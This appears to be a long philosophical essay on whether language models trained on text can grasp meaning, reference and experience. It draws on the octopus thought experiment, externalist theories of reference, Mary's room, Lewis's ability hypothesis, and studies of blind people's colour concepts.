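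In the bear scene, the octopus lacks both relevant text and the ability to match words to objects. A and B had mostly exchanged trivial notes, so it had never read anything about weapons or bears, whereas a language model has read hunting manuals, physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks. The octopus also can't pick out a stick or a coconut placed in front of it, and more messages of the same sort would not change that. But A can see the sticks herself, and what she needs from her adviser is a sentence such as "Tie your knife to the longest one". Whether a learner could write that sentence depends on how much of the relation between knives, sticks and bears is preserved in text.

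Bender and Koller respond that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many answers. This assumes that memorising is the only way to answer. But a child who has learned to add can do sums she has never met, and a learner that finds regularities in text might likewise answer new questions.

They also limit their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that marks one sentence as following from another, or from photographs paired with words. Since developers now train language models on people's ratings and on the results of running code, the argument does not strictly apply to today's systems as a whole, only to the part of their training that consists of predicting text.

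### What a learner can get from true statements

Program code often contains statements about its own results. A programmer may write "x = 3" and later "assert x == 3", which stops the program with an error if x is not 3. Most such checks succeed, so the text contains evidence about what the code does. Ordinary sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" provide similar evidence if people tend to say true things. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues worked out how much a learner could infer about meaning from such evidence in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021).

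Merrill and colleagues gave their imaginary learner more help than any text could. It can ask an infallible informant whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must use the answers to build an internal code for each expression, so that the codes show which expressions have equal values in any context where they can occur. Merrill and colleagues call this emulating the meaning. The goal is modest, because the learner must know that "2+6" and "4+4" are equal but doesn't need to know what number they stand for.

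Emulation is always possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. For example, "2+6" is 8 in every context. The learner can check all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one that equals "2+6". The first match is "8", so it records the position of "8" in the list. It stops at the same place for "4+4" and "1+7". Two expressions get the same position exactly when they are equal.

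In most programming languages, by contrast, the value of an expression can change with context. After "x = 2", the expression "x + 6" is 8, and after "x = 5", it is 11. English words such as "it" and "she" also change their reference from one context to another. Merrill and colleagues show that, for some languages of this kind, emulation from assertions is impossible. Their example is a family of programs that test whether a number n is below a secret limit, which may be any whole number or infinity. The learner can ask whether the test is true for any n it chooses. If the answer is yes for every number it tries up to 1,000, the limit could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, which would make the test false for 1,001 and everything above. The same problem remains however many questions the learner asks before it settles on its code, because a limit just above the highest number it tried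 would also fit all the answers.

This impossibility is real but narrow. A person who could only ask the same questions would also fail. The learner fails only because n has no upper bound and the definition of emulation allows no mistakes. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find the limit with about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder than code. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports similar experimental results. Language models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logical language learned to evaluate and compare them consistently, but did much worse when the researchers removed the transparency and kept everything else the same.

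A newer result also concerns context. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, set a limit on how often anyone could recover what a speaker meant from the words of an utterance alone. If S is what the speaker means, U the utterance and C the context, then

H(S | U) = H(S | U, C) + I(S; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who was there, and the second is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the words. Suppose the woman on the landing says "Take it" and is equally likely to mean the suitcase or her coat. The words leave one bit of uncertainty. If she is pointing at the suitcase, a listener who can see her has no uncertainty, so the whole bit comes from the context. No model that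 has only the words "Take it" will guess right more than half the time.

Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Chinese speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and a fifth of the lines omitted one. A simple rule was right 85% of the time by copying the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessing "I". The calculated ceiling on accuracy was about 93%, and none of six small and medium-sized models did considerably better than the rule. In a second test, speakers described one of three coloured chips to a partner who could see all three. They chose words to distinguish it from the other two, so the words alone left the exact colour uncertain, and again no model exceeded the ceiling.

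A native speaker of Chinese who saw only the subtitle would face the same limit. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as part of the context, and novels and chat logs contain plenty of that. So their result limits what a single line can convey, but it doesn't show that a learner who has the surrounding pages can't learn what the words mean.

### Meaning as a place in a network

Some philosophers deny that a word gets its meaning from a link to an object. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived justice, a prime number or a quark, yet people understand these words. Piantadosi and Hill think that many words for ordinary objects also get their meaning mostly from such relations. Postage stamps could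 be made of clear glass, too small to see, larger than a house, or sold and tracked entirely online, and they would still be stamps because people would still pay for them to have mail delivered. Likewise, force, mass and acceleration get much of their meaning from the equation that connects them, F = ma.

Text is full of such relations. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a model that assigns a high probability to stamps being affixed to letters for delivery has acquired part of the role of "stamp". As supporting evidence, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that even simple models that represent each word as a list of numbers place words in positions that correlate with people's ratings of how concepts relate. But it adds that conceptual role theory has traditionally required more than association, because a system must also draw the right inferences, such as that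 a letter with no stamp may not arrive. A model can meet this requirement without senses, and researchers can test whether it does.

Two words can have the same role but refer to different things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets drew the same inferences about what they called "water", but one population was talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. If Putnam is right, Piantadosi and Hill are wrong that the appropriate relations between concepts are enough to determine reference, unless those relations include some contact with the thing referred to. Still, both populations knew the same things about their liquids, such as that they boil and put out fires. The example shows that a network of concepts may fail to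 fix reference, but it doesn't refute the claim that such a network can hold a great deal of knowledge.

### Fitting words to things by their pattern

According to Xie and Alanwar, the computer scientist Anders Søgaard thinks a system can probably learn what words refer to from raw text, because the deeper statistics of which words occur together are stable across languages and across other media, such as images.

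A small example shows how this could work. Suppose that in text "suitcase" is very similar to "backpack" and somewhat similar to "ladder", while "backpack" and "ladder" are the least alike. Suppose also that photographs from a camera have been sorted into three unlabelled piles. Piles P and Q look very alike, P and R somewhat alike, and Q and R hardly alike. Only one of the six ways to assign the words to the piles keeps the similarities in the same order, so we can match P to suitcases, Q to backpacks and R to ladders without anyone pointing to an object and naming it.

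The method fails where the pattern of similarities is symmetrical. If "suitcase" and "backpack" were equally similar to "ladder", swapping them would fit the pattern just as well. Exact symmetry becomes rare with thousands of words, because there are far more similarities to match. Even "left" and "right", which look interchangeable, differ in text because most people write with the right hand and the heart lies towards the left.

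If Søgaard is correct, Bender and Koller's test with the separate text and photographs is hard but not hopeless. Xie and Alanwar cite findings that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model represent the distances between items more similarly, which the method needs. Bender and Koller discuss a related case, programs that learn to translate by training on each language separately. They accept that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest that one could instead conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding.

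A system with only text has the pattern of the words but nothing to match it to. Søgaard's argument therefore shows that such a system may be ready to connect its words to things as soon as it gets a camera, perhaps with few or no labelled examples. It gives less reason to think that the words are already connected to things.

### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a system may not have to connect its words to the things they refer to itself. They begin with ants at a picnic that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Meanwhile, a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result.

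Everything Luke knows about Peano comes from one short article that made the same mistake. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is clearly false, so something other than Luke's beliefs must connect the name to Peano.

The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed that the connection between a word and what it refers to is historical. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains, parents name a baby, others pick up the name from them, and it keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker. Putnam added that people defer to experts on what words refer to. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he is wrong, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches. This family of views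 is called externalism because it holds that something outside the speaker's head fixes what a word refers to.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply it to language models. People wrote the models' training text, using words whose histories go back to Peano, to water and to suitcases, whereas the ants' trails are bare shapes. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one sentence, a model's lack of experience with Peano can't be what stops its word from referring to him. Reference depends instead on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers who use the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think chatbots look more like Luke than like the ants, since chatbots converse in fairly normal ways, but they leave the question open.

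*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects to their argument that externalism shows only that a speaker can refer to something without knowing its nature, not that she can do so without intending to refer to it. Kripke's own account of how a name passes between speakers includes the new speaker's intention to use it as the previous one did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very elaborate, since small children use names successfully without thinking about speech communities. At most, children implicitly intend to go along with other people's usage. Whether a language model can have even that intention depends on what intending requires. If it requires consciousness or goals of one's own, critics can argue that models lack them. But the dispute is then about intentions, and a model's lack of sensory contact with suitcases no longer settles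 it.

Mandelkern and Linzen support this with the case of Izzy, a man kept from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with anyone is through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to use it and writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy is talking about the world outside, though he has never perceived any of it. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further and argues that a being could think without any senses. Reference may be harder for a machine than for Izzy, who has a human brain and presumably wants to get out. But if he can refer to things outside the chamber, experience of them isn't necessary for reference.

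Bender and Koller ask whether a learner could find out from text how words relate to things. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument doesn't refute theirs, because it is about whether the learner's words do relate to things, regardless of what the learner has found out. A model's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the model couldn't pick one out from a row of fruit.

### Reference through training

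Coelho Mollo and Millière offer another way for a model to refer without a body, based on the history of its training rather than on membership in a community. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because natural selection kept hearts for pumping. On their account, a model's internal states can have functions for a similar reason. If training kept a state because it varied with the weight of suitcases and so led to correct answers about them, then the state has the function of indicating weight. It can also be wrong, indicating "heavy" when a suitcase is light, and a state that can be wrong about suitcases is in some sense about them.

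This works best for training on feedback. When people reward a model for true answers, they select for states that track the facts. Training on text prediction rewards agreement with what people write, so a state could survive it by tracking the habits of caption writers instead of the weights of cases. When the captions are accurate, those habits match the weights, and it is hard to say which one training selected for. Feedback has the same problem if raters reward answers that merely sound right.

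Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, show how difficult the historical claim is to verify. They examined an agent in a simple simulated world and a set of word representations learned from text. In each case, they compared results with an internal mechanism on and off and found evidence that it contributes to present performance, but they could not certify that training had retained it for that contribution. So the selection theory gives a clear condition under which a model's states would refer, but good performance is not enough to show that a given model meets it.

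### Words as entries in a shared codebook

Xie and Alanwar combine several of these ideas by proposing that a word is an index into a codebook. In communications engineering, a codebook is a table of codes that sender and receiver both hold, so that a short code can stand for a long message. The word "car" takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand. The word can be so short because the listener already has the entry, a box on four wheels. A community builds and maintains the table, and each person fills in the entries from their own senses.

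On this view, text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can learn which entries are similar and how they combine. It can't get the content of the entries directly, because "the senses put it there". A model without sensors infers that content from neighbouring entries.

The picture explains how people build up shared codes. In an experiment that Xie and Alanwar describe, pairs of people repeatedly identified the same abstract figures. In an early round, someone called one figure a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. After several rounds it was just "the ice skater". An eavesdropper who heard only the last round would know that "the ice skater" was one of the figures and little else. One who heard every round would know about the arms and could probably pick the figure from a set of drawings. The octopus was in the second eavesdropper's position, at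 least for anything A and B had once described to each other.

But the proposal describes a loss of meaning only if a word's meaning is what each person privately stores under it. Xie and Alanwar's own evidence counts against that view. They cite a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different concepts for common nouns such as "penguin", though each person assumed that the others shared theirs. They also use Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a community in which everyone has a box that nobody else can look into and calls whatever is inside a "beetle". People can use the word in conversation whether or not the boxes hold the same thing. If people can mean something by "penguin" and "beetle" despite such differences, a model does not lose the meaning of the words just because what it stores under them is unusual or incomplete.

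"Content" in the codebook proposal also covers several things, and an entry can contain some without the others. Under "suitcase", a traveller may have stored that it is hollow and has a handle, how to swing one onto a luggage rack, and how the handle feels after ten minutes. The first is factual, and text states it outright. Xie and Alanwar's phrase "inferred from their neighbors rather than perceived" describes a different way to learn such a fact, but it is still a fact. For entries such as "mortgage" or "Tuesday", the senses supply very little anyway. So Xie and Alanwar go too far when they say that whatever a system can't look up in its own perception is lost, because a fact is lost only if the neighbouring entries don't reveal it either.

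The remaining part of the proposal is a claim about perceptual content. The traveller's memory of the handle does come from touching it, and it is at least doubtful that any arrangement of neighbouring words could reproduce that memory.

### How little it takes to refer

Mandelkern and Linzen's reply to the critics does the most to show that the words of a text-only system can refer. It answers the objection that such a system lacks contact with the things its words refer to, but leaves open whether a model can have the minimal intentions of a small child. The selection theory offers a second account of reference that may avoid that question, at least for models trained on feedback. Conceptual roles and matching patterns explain how a system could know a lot about suitcases, but they don't by themselves explain why that knowledge is about suitcases rather than some twin of them.

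If a model's words refer to things, its statements can be true or false. When it advises a father with a bad knee not to carry a 23-kilogram case, the advice would be about him and the case, and he could check it. Critics would then have to show that the model's sentences are wrong or that something else is missing, rather than dismiss them as being about nothing.

They may still be able to show that, because reference requires so little of a speaker. Luke refers to Peano although the only substantial thing he believes about him is false. A man who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to both. Someone born unable to feel pain can use the word "ache" to refer to what other people feel in their shoulders the morning after carrying a suitcase, without learning how it feels. The same person can also refer to balance, grip and timing without having the skill to carry the suitcase. A word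 can keep its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker, even when the skill and the feeling don't pass with it.

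## Is there knowledge that only living through something gives?

A person who has never had an aching shoulder can refer to aches, but she seems to lack some knowledge about them. Many philosophers think no description could supply it. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, explained why using bats, which perceive the world very differently from people. Most bats find their way by sonar. They shriek, and their brains use the echoes to work out the distance, size, shape and texture of the things around them.

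Nagel assumed that bats are conscious, which on his definition means that there is something it is like to be a bat, for the bat. Scientists can study echolocation in any detail, but he doubted that anyone could learn from the science what it is like to be a bat. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms and bad eyesight, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. At best he will learn what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. Imagination draws on the person's own experience, and Nagel thought that adding to that experience or taking parts away could not turn it into a bat's.

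Nagel argues that physics makes progress by setting aside how things appear to a particular kind of creature. A Martian with no eyes could understand lightning, because lightning is more than the flash people see. But if we set aside how a bat's experience appears to the bat, nothing of the experience seems to be left. If that is right, a description that any kind of creature could understand is the wrong kind of description to convey an experience.

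Nagel treated the barrier as a matter of degree, though. A point of view, as he used the term, belongs to a type of creature and not to one individual, so people can often say correctly what someone else's experience is like, but they do worse the more the other creature differs from them. He noted that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what having a bat's sonar is like.

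Nagel also proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way to describe experiences that even beings incapable of having them could partly understand. It might explain to a person blind from birth something of what seeing is like. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" would not help much, but the structure of perception might be easier to describe. A text can state, for example, that orange looks more like red than like blue. Nagel expected such a description to reach "a blank wall" eventually.

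### Mary and the colour television

Jackson (1982), in a paper reprinted as *The Qualia Problem*, made a similar point with a human being. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in vision and acquires all the physical information there is about it. In the passage that The Information Philosopher's *Frank Jackson* reproduces, she learns which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this ends with someone saying "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room, or somebody gives her a colour television. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and he drew a large conclusion from it, which he defended again in 1986:

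1. In the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees colours, she learns a further fact, about what seeing them is like.
3. So some facts are not physical, and physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, is false.

*The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this inference also assumes that if physicalism is true, Mary must be able to deduce all other facts from the physical ones. Many physicalists deny this, because nobody can get from "H₂O covers most of the planet" to "water covers most of the planet" by logic alone. Jackson answered that the deduction works if we add another physical fact, that H₂O is the clear stuff that fills the lakes. A complete physical account would include every such fact.

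Mary is much better informed than any AI system because her lectures have no gaps, unlike the web, where people rarely mention that bananas are yellow. So if she still lacks something, more text of the same kind would not provide it. Critics of AI can use her case to distinguish this loss from facts that text merely leaves out.

But Jackson's colour television makes the case less helpful to them. He treated watching one as just as good as leaving the room, and a television can show recordings. If he was right, some records can teach Mary what red looks like by causing her to see red. Her black-and-white lectures fail because they don't have that effect. Developers already train multimodal models on colour video. Whether the video produces anything in those models like what it produces in Mary depends on the model as well as on the data.

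Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia* (1998), he says that in our world "the redness of our reds can be deduced in principle" from enough physical information, although it seems otherwise. He now thinks that to have an experience is to represent the world as being a certain way. On that view, when Mary says "seeing red is like this", "this" does not pick out an extra feature of the experience. Jackson still thinks that something happens to Mary when she leaves the room, but he now says that she gains abilities. So his change of mind does not show that she could have got everything from her lectures. Nagel had not concluded that physicalism is false, only that nobody yet understands how it could be true.

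### If Mary learns a fact

*Mary and Propositional Knowledge* reports that most philosophers in the debate still think Mary learns a fact, and that other accounts remain "fairly marginal". One reason is that she can reason with what she has learned, as people normally do with facts. She might think, for example, that if seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*.

If she has learned a fact that doesn't follow from any physical description, a record would have to state it some other way, and it is hard to say how. A system that sorted tomatoes by colour, described sunsets well and predicted what people would say about them might still lack that knowledge.

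In 1982 Jackson was an epiphenomenalist, which means he thought that physical events cause feelings but feelings never cause physical events. If so, the ache in the woman's shoulder had no effect on her diary, and she would have written "my shoulder aches" without it. The same would be true of what she said aloud. David Chalmers calls this difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgment, and it affects people's reports of their own feelings as much as it affects any machine.

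Even on this view, the diary can carry information about the ache, because the same event in her brain causes both the ache and the entry. In the same way, a falling barometer is evidence of rain even though the rain doesn't move the needle. Human readers know from their own experience that people who write such things usually ache. A machine without feelings could learn that "ache" goes with inflamed muscles and bad moods, but it would have to rely on people's reports for the feeling itself.

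Some physicalists say instead that Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to an absent-minded historian of the United States who discovers that today is the Fourth of July. If these physicalists are right, the records contained the fact all along, and Mary lacked a way of thinking about it while she was in the room. Critics reply that the new way of thinking must explain why she seems to learn so much, and that it may reintroduce something non-physical.

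### Lewis's data bank

The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued instead that Mary gains abilities. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, used the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Someone who has tasted it can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict by imagining it whether he would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis thought that knowing what Vegemite tastes like consists in having such abilities. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988) lists them as the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

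Lewis denied that any information is missing, meaning that tasting Vegemite rules out no possibility that was open before. Mutual information likewise measures, roughly, how much an observation narrows the possibilities. If Lewis is right, the feel of a sticky handle is not a fact missing from the captions, and no calculation in bits could detect its absence. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that readers often take Lewis to deny that Mary gains any knowledge that something is so, which is a stronger claim than denying that she gains information in his sense.

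Lewis illustrated the account with an imaginary machine. One part is a data bank that stores the information people give it, reasons with that information and answers questions. The other part makes a template of every pattern it is exposed to and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. Such a machine need not be able to make templates of patterns it has never been exposed to. If it has a full description of a pattern but no template, Lewis says, it lacks an ability but not information, or at most it lacks the information "in usable form". He suggests that people may be rather like this machine.

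On this account, a record has to give the learner a template. Descriptions can sometimes do this. The child who knew boxes and handles could recognise her first suitcase from a definition, because she could build the new template from ones she already had. Lewis says only that a machine need not be able to make templates from descriptions, so his example doesn't show that no machine could.

Lewis also allowed that the abilities could be gained in other ways. Someone who had never tasted Vegemite might know what it tastes like if artificial means produced "counterfeit traces" of the experience in him. On Lewis's account, a system that got the abilities from its training would therefore lack nothing.

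But an AI system would need the right abilities. Lewis means the ability to recognise the experience of red, while a camera and a simple program that tell ripe tomatoes from green ones recognise only red things. Mary could even recognise a colour experience in the wrong way, by relying on an instrument. Suppose that on the day of her release someone hands her a banana dyed blue, to fool her about yellow. She could scan her own brain, find that its activity matches that of people seeing blue, and avoid the trap. Daniel Dennett takes such cases to show that we underestimate what complete physical knowledge would give her. Others see only a clever use of an instrument. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, objects that someone could have the ability to recognise an experience and still not know what it is like.

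Lewis and Nagel disagree about how to settle whether a machine could have experiences to recognise. Lewis understands pain in terms of its causal role, which includes leading a creature to judge that it is in pain and to recognise pain when it comes again. Nagel thinks a robot might have states with all the right causes and effects and still feel nothing.

Earl Conee proposed that Mary gains acquaintance with red, roughly as a traveller gets to know a city by visiting it. According to the encyclopedia article *Knowledge argument*, he held that acquaintance requires the most direct awareness a person can have of a thing, which for a quality means experiencing it. A record can provide this only by causing the experience, as a colour film can for a sighted viewer but a caption can't. A system that had all of Lewis's abilities but no experiences would still lack acquaintance, though its words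 and actions might never reveal this.

If "acquaintance" just means having the experience, text certainly loses it, but that loss is less interesting. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody ever denied that Mary has new experiences when she leaves the room. The claim that text gives no acquaintance with red then means only that reading about red is not seeing it. A critic who wants to draw conclusions about judgement still has to name a decision that goes worse without acquaintance.

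### Choosing to become a parent

In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that a person can't know what having a first child is like before having one. She calls any experience of this kind epistemically transformative. Cath (2018) sets out her argument in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*. Paul describes a couple who could afford a child and who try to decide whether to have one by comparing what parenthood would be like for them with what staying childless would be like. She calls this approach "little more than pleasant fiction", though most people would consider it sensible.

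Paul reasons that people can know what having a child is like only if they have had one, and that they must know this to estimate its subjective value, which is the value a lived experience has because of what it is like. She concludes that the couple can't estimate the value of parenthood beforehand, even roughly, because they have nothing to base an estimate on. In her view, stories don't help, since Mary's case shows that stories and theories do not teach anyone what a truly new kind of experience is like. Statistics don't help either, because they describe how other people found parenthood, and the couple want to know how it would be for them.

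Richard Pettigrew has replied that evidence about other people can guide such a choice, as have Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa. Suppose, for example, that among people much like the woman in this couple, 70% rate parenthood 10 points better than their childless lives, and 30% rate it 8 points worse. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, the expected value of having a child is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8, or 4.6 points higher than that of remaining childless. She can calculate this without knowing how either outcome would feel. Similarly, someone who has never tasted Vegemite can predict that he will dislike it if everyone who shares his tastes does.

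Such figures have practical problems. Parents may be reluctant to admit regret, which would be another case of reporting bias. It is also unclear who counts as a similar person. And a child can change what a parent cares about, so the points she awards afterwards may not measure what matters to her now. This last problem is hard, and feeling her future life in advance wouldn't solve it, because she would still have to decide whether to judge that life by her present standards or her future ones.

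These replies don't answer all of Paul's argument. She criticizes choosing by imagining what the experience would be like, and a couple who follow the figures are no longer choosing that way. Many people would not want to decide whether to have a child from statistics. But for estimating how the choice will turn out, thousands of parents' reports, which records can supply, may be more useful than the memories of a friend who has one child.

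### What a story can teach

Cath objects to Paul's other premise, that only parents can know what parenthood is like. He notes that philosophers say nobody can learn from books what an experience is like, yet people keep writing books to convey it. Karl Marlantes, a combat veteran, wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might have to fight and for politicians who might send them. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans. Cath thinks it would be misleading to insist that she has learned nothing about what war is like.

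His solution begins with ordinary questions about where, when and how. If someone shows you a photograph of the inside of a café in Norwich and says it serves the best coffee in town, you know a true answer to the question of where the best coffee is. But if you have never been to Norwich, you still couldn't find the café, and in most conversations we would say you don't know where it is. Similarly, Sherman knows many true answers to the question of what war is like, but doesn't know them in the way a veteran does. Cath (2024) returns to this tension in *Knowing What It Is Like*, where two requirements for knowing what an experience is like both seem plausible: having had the experience and knowing an answer to the question.

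Cath distinguishes three standards of knowledge of what an experience is like. Gold-standard knowledge comes from attending to one's own experience of the thing. Silver-standard knowledge comes from attending to other experiences one has had that feel similar in relevant ways. Bronze-standard knowledge is knowing truths about how the thing feels without drawing on either kind of experience. Books can give bronze-standard knowledge and, with luck, silver, but not gold.

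Suppose an ambulance officer reads Marlantes. She has never been to war, but she has often faced badly injured, terrified and sometimes violent people. From the book she learns which parts of combat feel like those call-outs, so she can use her memories as samples of what soldiers feel. Cath takes the idea of a sample from the philosopher Kendall Walton. In Walton's example, Emily imagines herself in the place of Oscar, who is exploring a cave, and begins to panic. She can think that Oscar feels like *this*, using her own panic in place of a description.

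So the reader must already have felt something that shares the relevant qualities with the new experience. She can learn from the book which qualities those are, but she can't get the earlier experience from it. If the woman with the suitcase writes that the handle cut into her fingers like an overfull shopping bag, a reader who has carried shopping home knows fairly well how it felt. A reader with no sense of touch would learn only that the two feelings are alike.

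Silver-standard knowledge also comes in degrees, improving as the borrowed experience gets closer to the real one. Separately, a person can know more or fewer truths about an experience. Cath compares two students of war who have never fought. One has studied only soldiers' guilt and shame, while the other has also studied their comradeship and elation. The second student knows better what war is like.

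A language model trained on thousands of memoirs might well hold more truths of this kind than any single veteran. But if it feels nothing, all its knowledge is bronze, because it has no samples to use. If it does have feelings, they may be so unlike ours that it understands our experience no better than we understand a bat's. Either way, readers can gain more from its sentences than the model itself has, because they can supply the feeling when it passes on the comparison with the shopping bag.

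Some recordings convey more of an experience than words do. In *Virtual Reality and Knowing What It Is Like*, Cath (2025) discusses the claim that a headset can be "the ultimate empathy machine", letting people at home learn what it is like to be a refugee or to live on the street. Critics find the idea absurd and dangerous. By the standards of Cath's earlier paper, a headset might give gold-standard knowledge of how a street looks at night, but at best silver-standard knowledge of having nowhere else to go, because the wearer knows she can take it off.

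Cath uses his distinctions to argue that Paul risks changing the meaning of "know what it is like" halfway through her argument. If the phrase means gold-standard knowledge, only parents have it. But it is far from clear that anyone needs gold-standard knowledge to estimate roughly what parenthood would be worth to her. Someone who has brought up younger siblings, babysat and talked to parents has a good deal of silver-standard knowledge, which may be enough. Cath admits that Paul has possible replies and that his criticism may not apply to her other examples. The criticism works less well for Mary, whose life in the room gave her only greys to draw on.

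The argument about records goes wrong in the same way if what records lose is gold-standard knowledge and judgement needs only silver or bronze.

### Three things to know about pain

The woman with the suitcase wakes up with a sore shoulder. She knows what the pain is like and that it is bad, but she may not know what would relieve it.

A patient with a sore shoulder can't tell from the pain whether ice, heat or a tablet would work best. Similarly, a toddler with an earache knows what the pain is like but has no idea what to do about it. Researchers find out which treatment works best by giving different treatments to many people and comparing the results. They need patients who feel pain and report it, but a pharmacist who has never hurt his shoulder can read what they found.

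A learner can also find out from records that pain is bad, since people say so, cry out and pay for painkillers. Records even show roughly how bad it is. Patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, and women who have both given birth and broken a leg can say which was worse. One patient's 6 may be another's 8, but a doctor who has been in pain faces the same difficulty, because she can't feel either patient's pain.

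One could object that pain is bad because of how it feels, so someone who does not know the feeling can know that pain is bad but not see why, like a student who accepts a theorem on her teacher's word. This might matter in cases that nobody has reported on. Suppose a company invents a harness for carrying luggage and wants to know whether people could bear its pressure on the collarbone for three hours. A designer can remember carrying a heavy rucksack and imagine how the harness would feel, while a system without feelings has to estimate the answer from what people have written about similar loads. The designer may understand better why the harness would hurt, but she could easily be wrong about the third hour, and only a trial would show whose prediction was better.

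Knowing that pain is bad is different from caring about it. A torturer may know exactly what his victim's pain is like, and that it is bad for the victim, and still continue. So a critic who thinks good moral judgement needs felt experience can't defend that view only by arguing that felt experience gives knowledge.

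## What do people understand of experiences they have never had?

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke described a studious blind man who had searched his books and questioned his friends to learn what the names of colours meant. One day the man said he now understood that "scarlet" was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke concluded that no amount of explanation could give a blind person the idea of a colour.

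Psychologists have tested many people who lack a sense or an ability that others around them have, so the evidence is no longer only Locke's anecdote and the imaginary case of Mary in her black-and-white room. These people hear and read what others say about the missing experience, which makes them the closest human comparison to a system that learns from records.

Comparing scarlet to the sound of a trumpet is less foolish than it seems. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), people matched tones of different pitch to the names of colours, and those born blind chose much the same tones as sighted people did. The exceptions were red and green, which the blind participants did not distinguish by pitch, so the result does not support the comparison for scarlet itself. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that early-blind people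 also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. They can hardly have learned this from seeing colours. These findings concern facts about the experience of colour rather than how red looks, and most of the studies below also concern facts about an experience.

### The colour circle

*Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (Marmor, 1978) tested 48 students. Sixteen had been totally blind since their first months, 16 had lost their sight later, at an average age of about 15, and 16 could see. Each student ranked the 36 possible pairs of nine colour names from most to least similar. Marmor then used a statistical procedure to place the names on a flat map, with the distances between them matching the judged similarities as closely as possible.

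All three groups produced a colour circle, running from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet. The early-blind group's circle only swapped two pairs of neighbours, gold with yellow and purple with violet. When Marmor asked these students how they had learned about colours, a few mentioned science classes. Most described chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, or advice on how to dress to please sighted people.

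The group result does not show how much individuals differed. The circle accounted for more than half of the variation in the rankings of every sighted student, but of only 7 of the 16 early-blind students. For one of the 16, it accounted for 8%. In all three groups, students with higher verbal intelligence scores fitted their group's circle better, so some of the scatter probably reflects the difficulty of ranking 36 pairs. Still, a person can evidently grow up hearing people talk about colour and learn little about how colours are related.

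Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had earlier tested six adults blind from birth and found only two loose clusters of colours, one warm and one cool. Marmor suspected that six people were too few to show the range of what blind people know. *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), in which Shepard and Cooper published their work, reported that all the totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision.

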